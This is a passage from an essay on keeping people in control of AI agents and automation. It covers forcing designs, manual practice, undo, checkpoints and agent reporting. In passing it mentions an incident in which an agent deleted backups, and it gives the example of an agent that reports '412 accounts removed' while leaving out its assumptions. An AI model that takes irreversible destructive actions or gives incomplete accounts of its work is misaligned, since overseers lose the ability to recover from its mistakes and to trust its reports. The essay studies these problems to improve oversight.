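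People chose which ingredient to remove, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, people either made a decision before seeing the suggestion and could then change it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it. The table shows how well they chose.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
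|---|---|---|---|
| Chose correctly, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs helped people reject bad suggestions but didn't improve the overall result, apparently because people also rejected good suggestions and lost about as much as they gained. When the AI was wrong, people using a forcing design still did much worse than people who had no AI.

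The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. People found the forcing designs more complex. They also tended to do best on the AI's wrong answers with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for companies selling such designs. For the whole decision, including the replacement, the improvement on wrong suggestions was clear only among people who enjoy mental effort.

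Forcing may still be worthwhile when a wrong suggestion does far more damage than a missed good one. It also gives people some practice at producing their own answers, although Buçinca and colleagues did not measure skill. For example, an endoscopist could examine an image before switching on the software's markings.

Longer delegated jobs are harder to handle this way. If the administrator decided on all four hundred accounts before seeing the agent's list, she would be doing the job herself. She could instead write down the accounts that must be kept, such as those for the nightly backup and the colleague on leave, and check whether they are on the list. This takes a few minutes and uses knowledge the agent may not have.

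### Taking the task back at intervals

Software can also return the whole task to the person from time to time. This is a form of *adaptive automation*, in which the division of work changes during the task. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested a simple version in 1996, in a flight simulation similar to the one used earlier to demonstrate complacency. After 40 minutes with an automated engine monitor, one group monitored the engines by hand for ten minutes and then returned to the automation. In another group, only those who had been monitoring poorly did this. Both groups later detected significantly more of the automation's failures than people who had used it throughout.

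Ten minutes of manual work improved people's monitoring for at least part of a session. They had learned the task only recently, so the improvement reflects better attention rather than recovered skill. It is unclear how often an office worker would need to switch to manual work.

Suppose the administrator does a random 40 of the 400 accounts by hand and compares her decisions with the agent's. If the agent has misjudged only two accounts, her sample has about a 19% chance of including at least one of them. If it has misunderstood a rule and got 20 accounts wrong, that chance is about 88%. So by doing a tenth of the work herself, she gets regular practice and a good chance of noticing that the agent has misunderstood her, but she will probably miss isolated mistakes.

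Changing who does what can cause problems. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) warns that too much adaptive automation can make the whole system perform worse, and that designers need to consider how people move into and out of automatic control. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007), in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload*, argue that if software changes the division of work without the user's knowledge or approval, the harm from its unpredictability may outweigh the benefits of automation. They prefer to let users decide when to hand work over. But users who have become complacent may not take the task back when they should. In the 1996 experiment, the schedule determined when users took it back.

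To protect skill over the longer term, Bainbridge suggested that operators control their plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or use a simulator if that was impractical. Aviation uses planned practice for the same purpose. In 2013, the FAA issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions, such as when the workload was low.

Casner's study suggests that this may train the wrong skills. His pilots still handled the aircraft fairly well, but without the computer they had trouble tracking their position and recognising faults. A useful schedule would have to include those tasks, which are difficult to practise safely with passengers on board. The administrator's equivalent would be restoring a test account from memory every few months, instead of clicking through a list the agent has already prepared.

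### Undo and fewer checkpoints

Shneiderman included reversible actions in his definition of direct manipulation, and reversibility matters at least as much for agents. In Horvitz's rule, undo reduces H. If the administrator can restore a deleted account in a minute, an unwanted deletion might be worth 0 instead of −4, and the threshold for acting falls from 89% to 62.5%. The agent can then ask less often without doing more harm.

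Undo works only if the user notices the error in time and the agent hasn't damaged the means of recovery. The law professor's agent couldn't reach the earlier versions of his notes, but the agent in the PocketOS incident deleted the backups too. If the system keeps deleted accounts for 30 days, undo won't help an administrator who discovers after six weeks that nothing has been backing up her files. The case for undo rests on reasoning and incidents like these, rather than on experiments that gave it to some people and not others.

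Researchers have also proposed fewer but more important checkpoints. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements: the agent asks before acting, acts and then shows the result for review, or runs freely until it meets a warning sign such as sensitive data or low confidence. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose varying oversight with the task, so that an agent has less freedom to send an email than to draft one. They also consider how serious a failure would be and how easily someone could verify the result.

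*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky and reversible the action is. It would relax the approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. This makes sense if somebody measures reliability properly. If an organisation counts only the errors its staff notice, the count could fall because staff have stopped checking, and the organisation could relax the requirements by mistake.

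The evidence for all these proposals is indirect. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that people review requests less well when they come too often or under time pressure, which is consistent with the decline over a session in Anthropic's test. But even fresh testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so the remaining prompts would also have to be easier to judge, for instance by showing what the command will delete.

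*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends testing whether people detect errors, how well they intervene, how much time and mental effort this takes, and whether they recover from the damage. By that standard, the number of approval prompts in a product is a poor measure of how well people oversee it.

### What can the model do?

The division of work depends partly on how the model behaves, such as whether it asks about ambiguous requests. Models often don't. Felder and colleagues cite research showing that language models ask fewer clarifying questions than people do. Agents in AM-Bench seldom asked for missing information, but in Ji's tests the rate varied widely between models and harnesses, so their developers can probably change it. There is some evidence that a well-chosen question helps. Developers judged AI-written code much more accurately when TiCoder had them choose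 between possible outputs.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that an agent should sometimes challenge a request that breaks no rule, because the request's meaning is too uncertain in context. An agent that constantly challenged requests would recreate the problem of too many prompts. Horvitz's thresholds are one way to limit these challenges, if the model's confidence is accurate.

An agent can also report clearly what it did. "I removed 412 inactive accounts" gives the administrator almost nothing to check. A better report would state that the agent used an inactivity limit of 180 days, that nine of the accounts had no named owner, and that it did not check whether any ran services. Even a clear report may not be enough, however. People who saw a display of an agent's assumptions found errors faster but not much more accurately.

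A model can teach when the user wants to learn. In the Turkish school experiment, giving students hints instead of answers largely prevented the harm to learning, but everyone knew that the purpose was to learn. At work, an agent often has no clear sign of whether the user wants to learn or just wants the job done.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to behave. It treats reliance on Claude as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but if they do want to improve, or if their dependence seems against their long-term interest, Claude should take that into account.

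OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has listed human agency as one of its five main values since October 2026. It is founded on faithfulness to human intent and normally treats people's instructions as the best guide to what they value. Human agency and faithfulness to intent could conflict when a trainee asks for an answer that he would learn more by working out himself.

Suppose the administrator's successor gives an agent a clear instruction to restore an account but doesn't say whether he wants to learn. The agent could restore the account and explain in two sentences why the account has to be restored before the mailbox. Or it could ask once whether he would like to try similar jobs himself, and remember the answer. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who did well with explanations had asked for them, and an unrequested explanation may go unread.

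Both documents describe what the companies intend, but they are not evidence that the models behave this way or that their users keep more skill. To measure the effect on skill, researchers could randomly assign new employees to an agent that follows such a policy or to one that simply does the work, and test them without AI several months later.

### Can automation and human control both be high?

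More than 20 years after his debates with Maes, Shneiderman argued in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that automation and human control are separate dimensions, so a design can have a lot of both. On Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, by contrast, the person has less say as the computer does more. One of Shneiderman's examples is the digital camera, which sets the focus and exposure while the photographer frames the picture, sees a preview and decides when to shoot.

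The autofocus camera that spoiled the photographs at the Atlanta debate gave no preview. Shneiderman's later example keeps the automation but adds one, which narrows the gulf of evaluation, the difficulty of telling whether a system is doing what the user wants.

Some of the experiments support him. People supervising four robots did best when they could use both automated plays and manual control. TiCoder's users left the programming to the software but still decided what the program should do. The script that deletes inactive accounts is an older example, since a person wrote the rule and the computer carries out every step.

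Other results show how much this depends on the person's attention. With eight robots, flexible control no longer helped. In He's study, people who could edit every plan and approve every action still did not do reliably better on average than people who could do neither. Those with this control often didn't recognise when to use it.

The camera is an unusually easy case. A photographer can judge the preview in a second, a bad picture does almost no harm, and there is only one decision to make at a time. Nobody can take in a preview of four hundred account deletions at a glance. The administrator's task would be more like the photographer's if the agent grouped the accounts by reason, set the doubtful ones apart and disabled all of them for a month before deleting them. High automation and high control therefore seem compatible only where a person can judge the software's work much faster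 than they could do it themselves.

Shneiderman's two dimensions also leave out skill. An administrator with excellent previews and a reliable undo button could keep full control over her accounts and still forget how to restore one by hand.
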